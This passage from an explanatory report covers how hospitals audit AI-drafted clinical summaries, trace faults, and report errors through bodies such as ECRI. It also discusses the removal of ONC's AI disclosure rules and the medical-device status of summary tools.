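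Reference cases require fewer summaries because the old and new models summarise the same patients. Suppose the update introduces an error in 8 percent of cases and removes one in 3 percent, which is also a net rise of five percentage points. About 340 patients would be enough to detect this rise, or 680 summaries instead of 1,380. The hospital still needs to audit current summaries because old reference cases cannot show how the model handles new types of note or question.

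Few hospitals can run audits this large every month. One compromise is to have software score many summaries and have clinicians review a random sample of them, including some the software approved.

### Finding and fixing the cause

Once a hospital finds a fault, it has to find the cause before changing anything:

1. **Classify the fault.** Reviewers decide whether it is an unsupported claim, an omission or unnecessary detail, and how much harm it could do.
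2. **Check the input.** They look for the relevant fact in the saved prompt. If it is missing or wrong there, the problem lies in the record or in the software that retrieves it.
3. **Check the model.** If the prompt contained the correct fact, they run the same prompt several times with the current model and the previous one. If only the current model makes the mistake, the update is the likely cause.
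4. **Check the instructions.** If both models make the mistake, the team rewrites the instructions and tries again.
5. **Fix the fault and rerun the reference cases.** The team reruns all of them, because a change that cures an omission may add unnecessary detail or new errors elsewhere.
6. **Tell users.** They need to know what went wrong, which summaries it may have affected and whether the problem is over.

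One complaint at Saint-Luc shows why the second step matters. A physician reported an omission and asked why the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology. The team found that the hospital's data interface had not indexed the pathology results correctly, so the assistant had never received them. Rewriting the prompt or buying a better model would not have helped. The physician's comment made the cause much easier to find. The other three physicians who reported omissions in summaries gave no details.

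Saint-Luc's project team reviews reports as they arrive and again at monthly meetings, and investigates the most serious ones first. Before switching to a new model, the team tests it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on its own standard tasks. Exam questions are a weak test of summarising, so the hospital's own tasks are probably more informative. A group of physicians then uses the new model with real patients for a fixed period, and the team releases or rejects it based on their feedback. These physicians can notice problems that the tests did not cover, but they may miss omissions, as other users do.

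At Stanford, clinicians' corrections to the automations go into the reference cases, so the team can check that old faults have not returned. But if a hospital adds only failures, the reference set will gradually become harder than normal work. The hospital should also keep a set of randomly chosen cases so that it can still estimate the usual error rate.

Stanford tells ChatEHR users about outages and other issues through a Microsoft Teams channel. A serious fault in a hospital course summary would require more than a message to users, because the signed summary may already have reached a family doctor. Someone needs to correct the summary and contact that doctor.

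A hospital that buys its tool has fewer options. Epic, for example, keeps the text of its hospital course prompt secret, so customers cannot carry out every step alone. They can report the fault to Epic, restrict the tool to settings where it works well, or turn it off, as Hartford did in its clinics.

### Who watches from outside the hospital

An organisation that collects reports from many hospitals can see a pattern in rare errors that a single hospital may see once and treat as accidents. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has run a free, confidential system for reporting problems with medical devices and technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report errors and near misses involving AI. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI can alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

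ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and covered many kinds of AI, so it cannot show how often summaries cause harm. The large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals lack a reliable way to detect AI errors. ECRI's new system will also miss errors, because it depends on someone noticing and reporting them.

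American hospitals are also about to lose a legal right to information about some of the tools they buy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of federally certified EHR software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they offer since January 2025. These include the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. Mondaq's legal analysis, *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*, concluded that the rule probably covered LLMs that certified developers supplied to support decisions. On that reading, the rule could cover Epic's summaries but not ChatEHR, which Stanford built itself.

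The federal health IT office, ONC, is removing both requirements. Its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. In the end it removed only 14, but it went ahead with dropping the AI disclosures, often called a "model card". ONC argues that lighter rules will give developers more time for their customers' needs and help new companies compete. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion.

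The disclosures are useful when a hospital is choosing a tool or trying to trace a fault to its design, but they were never a substitute for local monitoring. A hospital would not have learned from them that its own pathology results were missing from last week's summaries. Epic announced on 30 October that it would continue to give customers AI transparency documents and evaluation tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This is voluntary, and other companies may decide differently. Hospitals can still require the same information in their contracts, though small hospitals have less bargaining power.

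In Britain, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust has been piloting an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, as part of a government programme. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that senior doctors are concerned the tool could lose clinically relevant information and put patients at risk. If such a tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must legally monitor its safety after launch and report serious incidents to the regulator. Otherwise, more of the responsibility falls on the hospital.

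Whether a summary tool counts as a medical device depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A discharge tool selects the facts that the next doctor will see, and the doctor who signs the summary may not notice what is missing. This supports treating the tool as a device, although one can argue that it only rewrites existing notes and that a doctor remains responsible for the result. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian regulator of its assistant as a medical device made for use within the hospital, corresponding to class IIa, the second-lowest of the main European risk classes. But that assistant also answers questions about diagnosis and treatment, so a tool that only drafts discharge summaries may not have the same status.
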